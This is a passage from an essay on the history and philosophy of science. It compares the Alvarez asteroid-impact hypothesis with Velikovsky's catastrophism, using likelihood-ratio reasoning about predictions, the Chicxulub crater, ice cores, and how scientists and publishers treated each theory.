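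Lynn Rose replied that the annals do not record where anyone saw the eclipse, and that later compilers might have calculated the dates and inserted them. That would explain the agreement even if no one had observed the eclipse. But the compilers would have needed to calculate past solar eclipses accurately, and as far as historians know, Chinese astronomers could not yet do this when the annals were compiled.

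By 1982 Kogan was also arguing that the Alvarez asteroid was too small to have supplied the iridium or spread it so widely, and that a massive comet with a sweeping tail would explain both better. But a 10 km asteroid with the composition of a carbonaceous chondrite contains nearly 600,000 tonnes of iridium. Covering the whole Earth at the level measured at Gubbio would take about 41,000 tonnes, and even the much higher Danish level would take about 370,000.

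The comet would also have caused damage differently from the asteroid. In a passage quoted by The Skeptic's Dictionary, Morrison notes that Velikovsky's planets did their damage through tides, chemistry and electricity, not by striking the Earth. Velikovsky attributed even the Moon's craters to lava bubbles and electrical discharges rather than impacts. A passing comet could have dropped dust, but it would not have left a crater 180 km wide or shocked quartz around the world.

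## Predictions that could have failed

The Alvarez hypothesis implied a large crater a decade before geologists identified one. A successful prediction like this is much better evidence than an explanation of known facts, provided that the prediction follows from the hypothesis, was made before the result was known, and would probably have failed if the hypothesis were false.

Stating a prediction before the result is known stops the author from adjusting the hypothesis to fit the result, or from making fifty guesses and publicising only the three that came true. It does not change the prediction's likelihood ratio.

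### What the Alvarez team predicted in 1980

The team's earliest test was of the clay itself. Most geologists assumed it was ordinary mud. If the extinction had killed the plankton whose shells form limestone, only mud would have kept settling, and about 5,000 years of it would have made a layer like the one at Gubbio. In that case, the boundary clay should match the small amounts of clay in the limestone above and below. If it was dust from a crater, it should differ from the clay above and below, which should resemble each other. Alvarez and colleagues called this "quite a surprising prediction of the hypothesis" and reported in the same paper that it had come true.

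The prediction that the boundary clay would differ from the clays above and below it came true much more clearly in Denmark than in Italy. Apart from the iridium, the Italian clays were all roughly alike, with small differences suggesting that some of the boundary clay had come from elsewhere. The Danish boundary clay was very different from the clays around it, but it was especially rich in metals that form insoluble sulfides, and the team acknowledged that oxygen-poor water might have concentrated them. Readers also have only the team's word that the prediction came before the measurement.

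Asaro and Michel later ran a better test. If all the dust came from one crater, the clay should have the same composition everywhere. They compared Danish clay with clay from a drill hole in the central Pacific, and the two matched about as well as samples from two Danish sites a kilometre apart. Alvarez described the result in a 1986 talk in Stockholm and explained that they had compared places with similar ocean chemistry because oxygen in the water affects the trace metals.

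The prediction about dinosaurs was riskier because the available evidence contradicted it. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and rocks record its direction as they form. The plankton at Gubbio died out while the field was reversed, but Robert Butler and colleagues had placed New Mexico's last dinosaurs in the period of normal polarity that followed. Some critics suspected that part of the New Mexico record was missing, but Butler's group argued strongly against a large gap. Alvarez and colleagues wrote that the apparent difference in timing "will eventually be shown to be incorrect".

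The prediction that the boundary would lie in rocks of reversed polarity was correct. Luis Alvarez recalled that two groups reported in 1981 that it lay in rocks of normal polarity, but that later work placed it in a reversed zone in both cases. This is only limited evidence that the extinctions happened at the same time, because the reversed zone at Gubbio lasted about half a million years, and two extinctions could both fall within it and still be hundreds of thousands of years apart.

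Dinosaur fossils in Montana allowed a finer comparison. The palaeontologist William Clemens objected that the highest dinosaur there lay 2 metres below the iridium, which suggested that the dinosaurs had already gone. Luis Alvarez replied that dinosaur fossils are rare, so some gap is likely even if the animals lived until the impact. If fossils occur at random heights with an average spacing L, the chance of a gap longer than x is

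P = e^(−x/L).

The top 17 skeletons were about 1 metre apart on average, so a gap of 2 metres or more would occur about 14% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't count strongly against the hypothesis, but it doesn't support it much either. Alvarez gave a rate of about a centimetre a century for sediment in that area, so 2 metres would have taken 20,000 years to build up, and the dinosaurs could have died out at any point in that time.

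If the team's mechanism was right, plants should also have suffered, because they need light. Some of the leading specialists in fossil plants had told the team that the extinction did not extend to plants. The swamp deposit in the Raton Basin showed otherwise, because pollen from flowering plants dropped sharply in the same centimetre of rock where iridium peaked. Robert Tschudy of the US Geological Survey then looked for the same break in the pollen at other sites in the western United States. Whenever he found it, he sent samples to Orth's laboratory. According to Luis Alvarez, there was an iridium peak every time, though any of the samples could have lacked one. Since iridium peaks are rare, even a few such matches are strong evidence that the iridium and the damage to plants had a common cause.

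### Finding the crater

Richard Grieve, an expert on craters, told the Alvarez team that a 10 km asteroid would leave a crater about 200 km wide. In 1980 geologists knew of only three craters at least 100 km across. Two were far too old, and the third, Popigay in Siberia, was probably too young and too small. The team estimated about a two-in-three chance that the asteroid had fallen in the ocean. If it had, they did not expect anyone to find the crater, because maps of the sea floor were poor and much of the old floor had since sunk into the mantle.

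In 1986 Luis Alvarez, by then expecting a crater of about 150 km, was still explaining why nobody had found it, although the geophysicists Antonio Camargo and Glen Penfield already had. They had been looking for small variations in the magnetic field off Yucatán for an oil survey when, according to Physics World, they noticed an arc buried 600 to 1,000 metres down. When they combined their data with a gravity map that Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, had made in the 1950s, the arc turned out to be part of a circle 200 km across. They suggested it was either a volcanic caldera or an impact crater and presented it to a meeting of exploration geophysicists in 1981, where it attracted little attention. At around the same time, other scientists were discussing the Alvarez hypothesis at a separate conference.

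Alan Hildebrand of the University of Arizona searched for the impact site by studying the debris. Deposits near Waco, Texas, and blobs of impact glass in Haiti suggested that the asteroid had struck somewhere between North and South America. Then Carlos Byars, a science writer at the Houston Chronicle who had once worked for the same survey company as Penfield, told Hildebrand about the circle in Yucatán. According to Texas Monthly's *Cretaceous Crash*, the Arizona team contacted Penfield and tracked down an overlooked sample, from an old well, that contained shocked quartz.

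In *Chicxulub crater* (1991), Hildebrand, Penfield and colleagues identified the structure as an impact crater 180 km wide. Wells drilled there had passed through once-molten rock and glass, and broken rock with shock damage. The melted layer was about 380 metres thick, according to EarthDate. Hildebrand told The Scientist that the find had "dramatically changed the decade-long K/T debate".

A large crater of the wrong age would not have supported the hypothesis. Melting drives argon out of rock, and the argon builds up again as radioactive potassium decays, so geologists can use the amount of argon to calculate when the rock last melted. In 1992 Carl Swisher and colleagues used this method to date melted rock from Chicxulub to 64.98 million years ago and the glass from Haiti to 65.01 million, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. Geologists have since recalibrated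 the method, which moves both dates to about 66 million years. In 2013 Paul Renne and colleagues found that the impact and the extinction happened within about 32,000 years of each other.

### What the crater's age is worth

A rough likelihood ratio shows how much this agreement matters. The numbers are illustrative. Let H be the hypothesis that an impact caused the extinction, and suppose that the dates of the crater and the extinction agree to within a window of 0.2 million years. If H is true, they should agree, so the probability is close to 1. If H is false, the impact could have come at any time. With one impact of this size every 100 million years, the chance of one falling in the window is 0.2 ÷ 100, or 0.002. The ratio is

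1 ÷ 0.002 = 500.

Someone who had put the odds on H at 1 to 100 should now put them at 5 to 1 in its favour.

The possibility that the asteroid fell in the deep ocean does not change this result. If only one crater in three survives where geologists can find it, the chance of finding one of the right age falls to a third whether or not H is true, and the ratio is still 500. But it does limit how much a failed search could have counted against H. The chance of finding no such crater would have been about two-thirds if H was true and nearly 1 if it was false, so failure would have cut the odds on H by only about a third, whereas finding the crater would multiply them by 500.

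Multiplying the 500 by a similar ratio for the shocked quartz would be wrong, because by 1991 the quartz had already convinced many geologists that a large impact had occurred at the boundary. They would then expect its crater to be that age whether or not the impact had killed anything. The ratio measures how unlikely it is that a great impact and a great extinction coincided by chance, so it is little help in judging whether volcanism had weakened life beforehand.

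The palaeontologist Gerta Keller has long disputed that the impact and the extinction coincided. Keller (2011) argued that the signs of the two events lie at different levels in the rock, and that other researchers so strongly expected the levels to match that they ignored the gap. Based on deposits in Mexico and Texas, Keller put the impact about 300,000 years before the extinction. If that were right, the prediction would have failed. Most specialists think giant waves and underwater landslides laid down the sediment between the two levels within days. The iridium that Goderis and colleagues found inside the crater supports this view, because it lies just below the first ordinary limestone of the new period.

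### Iridium at other extinctions

The Alvarez team also suggested that impacts might have caused the other four great extinctions, since asteroids of this size should hit about as often as such extinctions occur. They called for iridium measurements at the geological boundaries marking those extinctions.

The Alvarez team's prediction that other extinction boundaries would also contain excess iridium was risky until they added a proviso from Shoemaker. A fresh comet is mostly ice, so it could raise the same dust cloud without leaving noticeable iridium. Shoemaker thought that comets of the necessary size might hit the Earth twice as often as asteroids. The team therefore wrote in advance that a lack of iridium at, for example, the Permian–Triassic boundary would not invalidate their hypothesis.

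The excuse was physically reasonable, but they did not work out how much it could explain. If two in three impacts are by comets, the chance that comets caused all four of the other great extinctions is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. Finding no meteoritic iridium at any of those four would therefore count about five to one against the idea that impacts caused all five.

The Permian–Triassic extinction, about 250 million years ago, was the most severe of the five major mass extinctions. A Chinese group reported a large rise in iridium there, but the Berkeley team found a sharp drop in iridium in clay from the same layer of the same quarry. The Chinese group later lowered its figure to roughly match Berkeley's. Luis Alvarez remarked that when two laboratories disagree about iridium, the lower figure is usually right, because accidental contamination can easily add iridium to a sample but no accident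 can remove it. Orth's group did find extra iridium near the Late Devonian extinction, but concluded that living things had concentrated it from seawater.

The search had some success with lesser events. Researchers found two or three closely spaced spikes from about 38 million years ago, and the Berkeley team found another from 11 million years ago. These dates and that of the end-Cretaceous extinction were consistent with a proposed 26-million-year cycle of extinctions, which some physicists attributed to an unseen companion of the Sun called Nemesis.

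In his Stockholm talk, Luis Alvarez conceded that the end-Cretaceous extinction was the only great extinction certainly caused by an iridium-rich body. He proposed that icy comets had caused most of the others. He also offered a new test of this proposal, which could otherwise have protected the theory from any result. An icy comet would still shock quartz, so geologists should find shocked quartz at most of the extinction levels.

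Researchers did not find evidence of an impact at most other mass extinctions. EARTH Magazine's *Do impacts trigger extinctions?* describes how each claim of another example drew doubters. After three decades of such work, Racki (2012), in *The Alvarez impact theory of mass extinction*, judged the search "largely unsuccessful", with the end-Cretaceous as the one outstanding exception. Racki blamed a "great expectations syndrome", in which researchers forced complicated fossil records to fit a single cause. The general theory that impacts cause mass extinctions has therefore mostly failed, but the claim about the end-Cretaceous survives because it has its own evidence.

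### Predictions after the fact

Luis Alvarez claimed that the hypothesis had undergone fifteen tests, "all passed with high marks". The count is generous. One of the fifteen was that an impact of this size was likely to happen in the time available, which the team knew before they published. Several others, including shocked quartz, were what he called postdictions, consequences that the team could have predicted but did not. He argued that postdictions test a theory as well as formal predictions do.

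He was right in the case of shocked quartz. Geologists already knew that impacts produced it, so the team's hypothesis implied shocked quartz before Bohor found any, and they could not have adjusted it afterwards to do so. Explaining a result after the fact is much weaker evidence when the hypothesis is vague enough to fit several results.

Velikovsky's daughter, Shulamit Kogan, used the same kind of argument in a letter to *Physics Today*. She admitted that he had not predicted the large amount of argon-36 on Venus but said that it corroborated his theory. She made a similar point about the planet's backward rotation, which existing models did not explain. But nothing in *Worlds in Collision* implies a particular amount of argon-36. A finding that surprises conventional astronomers is evidence for Velikovsky's theory only if the theory made that finding more likely.

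The 1980 paper wrongly predicted that the dust would stay in the stratosphere for several years. The dust would have fallen within months, too soon to drift from one hemisphere to the other, yet the iridium was in both. Computer models then showed that the fireball would throw debris above the atmosphere, from where it could reach the whole Earth in about an hour. This explained both the global spread of the iridium and the widespread spherules.

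### Hot Venus and noisy Jupiter

Velikovsky's defenders have a better case on predictions than on physics. In *Worlds in Collision* he argued that, after such a violent, recent history, the core of Venus "must still be hot". At the time, astronomers knew only that the cloud tops were at about −25°C. As late as 1959, one estimate of the average surface temperature was 17.5°C, barely warmer than the Earth. By 1961 radio measurements had put it at almost 600 K (more than 300°C), and the astronomer Cornell Mayer admitted that this was higher than anyone would have predicted.

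Velikovsky's other famous success was a prediction about Jupiter. On 14 October 1953 he told an audience at Princeton that the planet was cold but its gases were in motion, and that it probably sent out "radio noises as do the sun and the stars". The following June he asked Albert Einstein to help arrange a search. In April 1955 Bernard Burke and Kenneth Franklin of the Carnegie Institution announced that they had detected strong radio signals from Jupiter. They had found the signals by accident and recorded them for several weeks before identifying the source.

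In a letter to *Science* on 21 December 1962, the Princeton physicist Valentine Bargmann and the Columbia astronomer Lloyd Motz confirmed that Velikovsky had left the text of his lecture with each of them soon after giving it. They wrote that they disagreed with his theories but wanted to establish his priority on Venus and Jupiter, and they urged colleagues to re-examine his other conclusions objectively. The letter is reproduced in velikovsky.info's *On the Recent Discoveries Concerning Jupiter and Venus*.

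The letter shows that Velikovsky made both predictions in advance and that the results surprised many astronomers. But the Jupiter prediction does not follow from his history of the Solar System. Jupiter's radio noise comes from charged particles trapped in its strong magnetic field, and the planet could have such a field whether or not it had ever thrown out another planet. Sagan made this objection in a passage quoted on velikovsky.info, adding that Velikovsky had not predicted any of the signal's distinctive features.

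Velikovsky believed that electromagnetic forces helped to steer the planets, so he thought radio noise from Jupiter would support his theory, and he offered to stake his debate with Einstein on it. But a planet can emit radio waves without exerting a noticeable force on its neighbours, so the discovery of the noise gives little support even to his belief about electromagnetic forces. It gives almost no support to his claim that Venus came out of Jupiter, because the noise is about equally likely whether or not that happened.

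Burke and Franklin were blunter. They told Velikovsky's publisher that Velikovsky had made so many wild speculations that an "occasional near miss" was to be expected and "could never be regarded as a true prediction". Velikovsky printed their reply in *A Near Miss*. They were hardly neutral, since the publisher was asking them to share credit for their discovery, and they did not count Velikovsky's speculations. But they were right that the number matters. Ten independent predictions with a one-in-five chance each will produce at least one success 89% of the time.

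The heat of Venus does follow from Velikovsky's theory, so it deserves a calculation. Again, the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of a hot Venus is 0.9 if he was right and 0.5 if he was wrong. The ratio is

0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8,

which is weak evidence in his favour. The 0.5 may seem too high, given how surprised astronomers were. But Rupert Wildt had argued for a hot surface in a leading astronomical journal ten years before *Worlds in Collision*, on the grounds that carbon dioxide would trap the Sun's heat. Velikovsky also gave no temperature, so a wide range of results would have counted as a success. Donald Menzel, the director of Harvard's observatory, pressed this point too far when he wrote that liquid air is hot compared with liquid helium. Nobody would have called Venus hot if its surface had been at the temperature of liquid air.

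A defender might lower the 0.5 to 0.1 to reflect what most astronomers expected in the 1950s, which would make the ratio 9. That is respectable evidence, but it would raise odds of one in a billion to only nine in a billion. Velikovsky's explanation of the heat has also held up less well than his prediction, because Venus gives off about as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun.

### Hydrocarbons and the count of hits

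Velikovsky's riskiest prediction, in the same chapter, was that Venus "must be rich in petroleum gases". He inferred this from his claim that the comet's tail had dropped petroleum and food on the Earth. The prediction was close to the centre of his theory, and few astronomers expected Venus to have such gases. Wildt had considered the idea and given it up.

Velikovsky's prediction that Venus had hydrocarbons seemed for a while to have succeeded. After Mariner 2 flew past the planet in 1962, press accounts reported that it had found them. In *Aftermath to Exposure*, Ralph Juergens, a supporter, counted this among Velikovsky's successes. In 1963 the Princeton geologist Harry Hess wrote to Velikovsky that he did not know of any specific prediction Velikovsky had made that had since proved false.

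The reports were mistaken. Sagan later wrote that neither Mariner 2 nor any later study had found hydrocarbons in the atmosphere. In the early 1970s astronomers worked out that the clouds are sulfuric acid. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *A Scientist Looks at Velikovsky's "Worlds in Collision"* lists the papers. If the probability that Venus has no hydrocarbons is 0.1 under Velikovsky's theory and 0.9 under the alternative, the ratio is 1 to 9 against him. Multiplying this by the 1.8 for the heat gives a combined ratio of about five to one against the theory for his two main predictions about Venus.

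Supporters usually counted Velikovsky's successes without considering how important each one was. *more velikovsky paraphernalia* (2012) describes a July 1971 circular in which a group of them in Texas listed predictions that the Moon landings seemed to have confirmed. Slides from a physics lecture at Carleton University more fairly give points to both Velikovsky and conventional astronomers. On the ten lines about Venus, the Moon and Jupiter, Velikovsky leads by five points to three. But the points differ greatly in importance. He gets one for saying that Venus has a thick atmosphere, which is compatible with almost any history of the planet. The astronomers get one for the Moon's craters, which turned out to be billions of years old. Velikovsky had dated them to about 1450 BC, so their age contradicts part of his story.

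Some of Velikovsky's celebrated successes were partial or not really his. In 1956 he suggested that the Earth's magnetic field reached as far as the Moon. Menzel replied that it ended within several Earth diameters. Each was partly right, because the field ends fairly close to the Earth on the side facing the Sun but trails beyond the Moon's orbit on the other. Juergens also cited an enormous electric charge on the Sun. In 1952 Menzel had tried to refute Velikovsky's theory by calculating that it would require the Sun to have a potential of 10¹⁹ volts. Eight years later, the Australian physicist V. A. Bailey proposed a charge that would give the same figure, but astronomers have found no sign of it.

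### Ancient records and the missing layer

Velikovsky's theory also implied that astronomical records from before the last catastrophe should not fit today's orbits. Newton's test with the eclipse of 709 BC, described in the previous section, contradicted this. Babylonian tablets offered a test with Venus itself. They list the dates on which the planet appeared and disappeared over 21 years under King Ammisaduqa, whose reign historians place before Velikovsky's first catastrophe. Velikovsky thought they showed Venus moving irregularly. The mathematician Peter Huber found that most of the dates fit the present orbit if scribes had made a moderate number of copying errors. Rose and a colleague disputed his analysis, and the tablets are not decisive because the surviving copies are late and damaged.

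Evidence from ice is much harder to dispute. Snow that falls on Greenland in summer differs from winter snow, so researchers can count the years in an ice core, much as they count tree rings. The snow also traps dust and volcanic acid. In Velikovsky's account, a comet showered the Earth with dust and volcanoes erupted everywhere about 3,500 and 2,700 years ago, so ice from those times should contain thick layers of dust and acid.

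Leroy Ellenberger, the *Kronos* editor who had corrected Sagan's calculation about Venus, came to see this as the best evidence against Velikovsky. Ellenberger had been a committed supporter, with Velikovsky's permission to sell T-shirts that said "Velikovsky's right!" In 1981 he was still asking in *Physics Today* why no scientist had produced a valid refutation in thirty years. His confidence began to weaken in January 1982, when he was promoting Velikovsky's work at a scientific meeting in Washington and met a journalist whose objections he could not answer.

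Ellenberger set out the ice-core evidence against Velikovsky in *Nature* in 1985. Researchers could count the annual layers in a Greenland core called Dye 3 back at least 7,200 years without a break. The core contained none of the heavy dust layers that Velikovsky's catastrophes should have left, and eruptions in the period when he placed them had left about as much acid as single eruptions in recent times. Ellenberger thought this evidence more decisive than the Babylonian tablets. He resigned from *Kronos* in December 1986 and spent years trying to persuade his former colleagues to accept the ice cores, with little success.

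## The proponents' standing and how scientists treated them

A good reputation can lead a scientist's colleagues to read a claim and check it, but it does not guarantee that they will accept it. Several established scientists gave Velikovsky a hearing, but he persuaded none of them. John Roeder's review of Gordin's book for the American Physical Society names five who listened to him courteously, including Einstein, Hess and Bargmann.

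Velikovsky also got a public hearing when the American Association for the Advancement of Science invited him to speak at its annual meeting on 25 February 1974 (Wasserman, *Some Should Not Be Heard*, 1977). Peter Huber, a mathematician who had studied the Babylonian Venus tablets, was also on the panel. He recalled in *A Conversation with Peter Huber* (2008) that half the audience was for Velikovsky and half against, and that neither half would accept any arguments. By his account, Velikovsky insisted that the theories must be wrong because they disagreed with his evidence, while Sagan insisted that the evidence must be wrong because it disagreed with the theories.

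### Two careers

Luis Alvarez had won the 1968 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on subatomic particles. He had worked on radar and the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and later used cosmic rays to search an Egyptian pyramid for hidden chambers. He was not an expert on extinctions, but his colleagues had much of the knowledge he lacked, although none of them was a palaeontologist. Walter Alvarez knew the rocks at Gubbio. Asaro and Michel had spent years measuring trace elements in ancient pottery, and in the 1970s they had helped show that a brass plate supposedly left in California by Francis Drake was a modern fake.

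The team's position gave them prestige and access to a nuclear reactor and gamma-ray counters that could measure one sample for 16 hours. They published in *Science*, where geologists, chemists and physicists would see the paper. They reported their sites, methods and measurements, so anyone who distrusted a Nobel laureate's opinion about dinosaurs could collect clay from the same cliff and measure it. Jan Smit, a Dutch geologist with no comparable reputation, reported an iridium peak from Spain in the same year.

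Luis Alvarez's Nobel Prize did not guarantee that geologists would consider the impact hypothesis. Most of them had ignored the chemist Harold Urey, also a Nobel laureate, when he attributed extinctions to comets in 1973.

Velikovsky had a wide education but no post in astronomy or geology. According to the London Review of Books, he came from Vitebsk, studied at Montpellier and Edinburgh, and took a medical degree in Moscow in 1921. He learned psychoanalysis from Freud's pupil Wilhelm Stekel and practised as a psychiatrist until he fled the Nazis in 1939 and settled in New York. He held no academic appointment after that and seems to have lived on an inheritance, a few patients and, later, royalties and lecture fees.

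*Worlds in Collision* grew out of Velikovsky's disagreement with Freud, who had argued in his last book that Moses was an Egyptian. Velikovsky wanted to defend the biblical account. Gordin found that Velikovsky considered history, not astrophysics, his main contribution. But most historians ignored the book, while scientists and historians of science attacked it on scientific grounds.

The book was a trade bestseller that magazines had promoted before publication. It contained many footnotes but no measurements of Velikovsky's own that a laboratory could repeat. Abraham Sachs, a leading authority on cuneiform, checked the footnotes that dealt with cuneiform texts. *Science Spoofs, Physics Pranks and Astronomical Antics* (2021) quotes his verdict that Velikovsky had cited his sources with "amazingly high accuracy" but had made more errors and false conclusions than Sachs had time to list.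 An ordinary reader could confirm that the references existed, but it took a specialist like Sachs to see that they did not support the text.

### The pressure on Macmillan

Macmillan, which published Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* in April 1950, was the foremost publisher of science books in the United States, according to the Linda Hall Library. Astronomers could have ignored a book of popular mythology, but they were alarmed that Macmillan was presenting this one as a contribution to science.

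Harlow Shapley, the director of Harvard's observatory, and others wrote to Macmillan to object before it published Velikovsky's book. According to the London Review of Books, scientists also threatened to boycott the firm's textbooks and arranged hostile reviews. Some asked whether Macmillan had sent the manuscript to reviewers, which it had. Macmillan published the book anyway, but then gave in, transferred it to another publisher while it was a bestseller, and dismissed the editor responsible. A museum scientist who had praised the book and planned a planetarium show about it lost his post and never held a scientific job again.

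Einstein thought that both Velikovsky and the campaign against him were wrong. Shortly before he died in 1955, he told the historian I. B. Cohen that *Worlds in Collision* "really isn't a bad book" and that its only trouble was that it was crazy. According to Cohen, Einstein also called it "an evil thing" to pressure a publisher to suppress a book. *Contributions of Albert Einstein to Earth Sciences*, which reviews nearly nine years of letters between the two men, concludes that Einstein was mainly reacting to how other scientists had behaved. He did become more willing to explain some events by catastrophes, but he was defending Velikovsky's right to challenge the accepted picture, not the alternative Velikovsky proposed.

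The campaign also backfired. The chemist Henry Bauer, who wrote a book on the affair, argues in a 2013 review of Gordin that the fuss brought Velikovsky far more publicity than silence would have. It also let him compare himself to Galileo. Some scientists made this easier by condemning Velikovsky's book while saying they had not read it. Velikovsky did the same when Donald Patten published a rival theory of catastrophes, calling it worthless while acknowledging that he had not read it.

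### Polanyi's case for ignoring implausible work

Velikovsky's defenders complained that scientists had rejected him without testing his claims. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, thought this was roughly what had happened and that the scientists had been right. In *The growth of science in society* (1967), he argued that scientists take up and test only ideas they already find plausible. They judge plausibility by an intuition trained on everything else they know, and they cannot prove at the time that the judgement is correct.

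Polanyi had given the practical reason in *The Republic of Science* (1962). Journals steadily receive work from cranks and bunglers, who would swamp them if editors did not turn most of it away. If one implausible manuscript in a thousand is right, and a proper check takes an expert a month, finding the good one would take about 83 years of expert work. These numbers are illustrative, but most astronomers would find the job unattractive even at a much higher success rate.

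Polanyi did not think a scientist's standing exempted his claims from being dismissed as implausible. His example was Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist who in 1947 published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to give a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. If the result had been real, it would have been a greater discovery than nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could not find the mistake, but they did not believe the result or think the experiments worth repeating, and he concluded that they had missed nothing by ignoring it.

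The trouble with this filter is that scientists use it to judge new ideas by old ones. Jha explains that, in Polanyi's view, scientists accept or reject theories from within the same framework of shared knowledge that guides their research. A correct idea that contradicts a mistaken part of the framework will therefore look implausible. According to a passage about Polanyi reproduced by Mars Hill Audio, the network of authorities that applies the filter also controls university appointments and the acceptance of papers, and it may suppress a valuable new idea.

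Polanyi knew this from experience. As a young man he proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, and he presented it in Berlin with Einstein in the audience (Holton 1992). Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber thought it ignored recent discoveries about the electrical structure of matter, and Polanyi's reputation barely survived. In 1930 quantum mechanics supplied the kind of force the theory needed, but general acceptance took decades longer. Looking back in *Science* in 1963, Polanyi still concluded that science could not do without such authority, though he considered it a constant danger to progress.

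Polanyi defended a rule that had hurt him, but his own case also shows that the defence depends on rejected ideas staying available. He had been able to publish his theory, so chemists could return to it when the physics changed. A rule that only delays good ideas does limited damage. Polanyi's argument justifies an astronomer who declines to spend a month on *Worlds in Collision*, or a journal that declines to print an article by Velikovsky. It does not obviously justify threatening a publisher so that other people can't buy the book.

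Critics still worry that the filter might stop good ideas. *Gatekeeping* (2026) applies this objection to cold fusion. In 1989 two electrochemists claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. One of them, Martin Fleischmann, was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and the claim received enormous attention. Laboratories around the world tried the experiment, most failed to reproduce it, and the subject soon became disreputable. *Gatekeeping* calls these early years a "landmark failure of responsible gatekeeping", whatever happened to the field afterwards, and argues that the editors of *Nature* should have deplored the mockery instead of promoting it. That complaint about manners is reasonable, but most physicists still think the original claim was false, so cold fusion is a doubtful example of the filter stopping a correct idea.

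### Gordin on the word "pseudoscience"

Gordin, a historian at Princeton, is more interested in why scientists called Velikovsky's work pseudoscience than in whether they were right to reject it. In *Separating the Pseudo From Science* (2012), he points out that scientists consider many doctrines wrong without calling them pseudoscience, and that nobody has ever considered himself a pseudoscientist. He calls the word "a term of abuse" that some scientists use against people they find threatening.

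American scientists had reasons to feel threatened in 1950. The government had given them large sums since the war, and they feared that political control would follow. Stalin had just replaced genetics in Soviet biology with the doctrines of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. At home, anti-communist investigators were harassing prominent scientists. A bestseller that contradicted physics, from a publisher of science textbooks, looked more dangerous then than it does now. Urey was still complaining in the 1960s that "anyone can publish anything", and he wanted science to become aristocratic again.

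Gordin also doubts that any single test separates science from pseudoscience. He told WHYY's *The shadows of science* that astrology, intelligent design and cold fusion are pseudoscientific for different reasons, so critics have to debunk them one at a time. If scientists name a distinguishing mark, such as peer review or testable predictions, pseudoscientists adopt it. The London Review of Books suggests, as a rule of thumb, being suspicious of anyone who makes an elaborate display of how scientific they are. Velikovsky's footnotes are such a display. But an outsider with a sound idea would also have good reason to stress his method, since he has no reputation to rely on.

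Gordin's thesis explains why scientists were angry at Velikovsky better than it explains why they rejected his ideas. Gordin deliberately leaves aside whether Velikovsky was correct, and Bauer objects that this could distort the history, because people ought to react differently to plausible and implausible claims. Bauer is an awkward source for this objection, since he denies that HIV causes AIDS and calls himself a "denialist". The evidence that HIV causes AIDS is overwhelming. But his own case supports his objection, because nobody can tell whether doctors have treated him unfairly without looking at that evidence.

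The threat scientists felt also cannot explain why they rejected Velikovsky's catastrophism but accepted the Alvarez hypothesis. The Alvarez team threatened a whole profession, and its members responded much as astronomers had responded to Velikovsky.

### Attacks on the Alvarez team, and by its leader

A physicist, a geologist and two chemists had announced the answer to the most famous problem in palaeontology. Brysse (2003) reports in *'Off-Limits to No One'*, a thesis on the dispute, that most vertebrate palaeontologists accepted that an impact had happened but rejected it as the only cause of the extinction. Their colleague Steven Stanley admitted that some of the new research on extinctions came from a "chauvinistic impulse" to show that astronomers did not have simple answers to complex geological problems. When the New York Times reporter Malcolm Browne surveyed 118 palaeontologists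 in October 1985, only a handful thought that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Robert Bakker, one of the best-known dinosaur experts, told him that the arrogance of the impact theorists was "simply unbelievable".

In an editorial of 2 April 1985, headed "Miscasting the Dinosaur's Horoscope", the editors of The New York Times advised astronomers to leave it to astrologers to look for the causes of earthly events in the stars. They thought volcanoes, climate or sea level were more likely causes of extinctions. They were mainly criticizing the newer idea that a companion of the Sun caused extinctions at regular intervals, but the comparison with astrology applied to any attempt to explain extinctions by events in space. By then Orth's group had found the iridium in deposits from a freshwater swamp, and Bohor's group had reported shocked quartz.

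Some critics never accepted the impact theory. In 1996, five years after geologists identified the Chicxulub crater, the geologist Charles Officer and the science writer Jake Page published *The Great Dinosaur Extinction Controversy*, in which they attacked the theory as bad science and blamed volcanism and changes in sea level instead.

Luis Alvarez was at least as rude as his critics. In January 1988 he told the New York Times that palaeontologists were "not very good scientists" and "more like stamp collectors". He dismissed Clemens, who had raised the problem of the gap below the iridium in Montana, as incompetent. Dewey McLean, a geologist who blamed the Deccan eruptions, complained that Alvarez had tried to damage his career. Alvarez denied this, but said that nobody invited McLean to conferences any more.

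Alvarez's contempt for palaeontologists arose partly because his standing in physics led him to undervalue their field. Without them he would not have known there was an extinction to explain, and he relied on their work for the disappearance of the foraminifera and the survival of small land animals. He did have a point about dinosaurs, whose bones are too rare to show whether the animals died out suddenly. Dale Russell, a palaeontologist, said that the last nine million years of the Cretaceous had yielded only 311 skeletal fragments worldwide, and he called it "crazy" to study the extinction by counting them.

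Alvarez's fame drew attention to his hypothesis and probably made some palaeontologists more determined to resist it. The shocked quartz, which a different group found, did much more to settle the argument.

### Readers who cannot check

Most people have to judge such disputes without being able to check the evidence. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes this difficulty in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first posted in 2013. When he was young, he read Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which redates Egyptian history by centuries, and found it so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and the cycle repeated several more times.

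He escaped by reading other writers of the same kind. Each had evidence that seemed irrefutable, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since some of these convincing books had to be wrong, he decided that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he chose to believe the professors of archaeology.

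Alexander explains this with probability. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his original opinion. Intelligence offers limited protection against false arguments, since even Sagan and the professor of Semitic studies each judged Velikovsky most leniently outside their own fields.

Nearly all experts agree about *Ages in Chaos*, so a reader can easily defer to them. Deferring was harder with the dinosaurs' extinction in 1985, because geochemists and palaeontologists disagreed about how much the impact had killed. Most specialists on both sides accepted that the impact had happened, however, so a reader who believed only what both sides agreed on would have been right.

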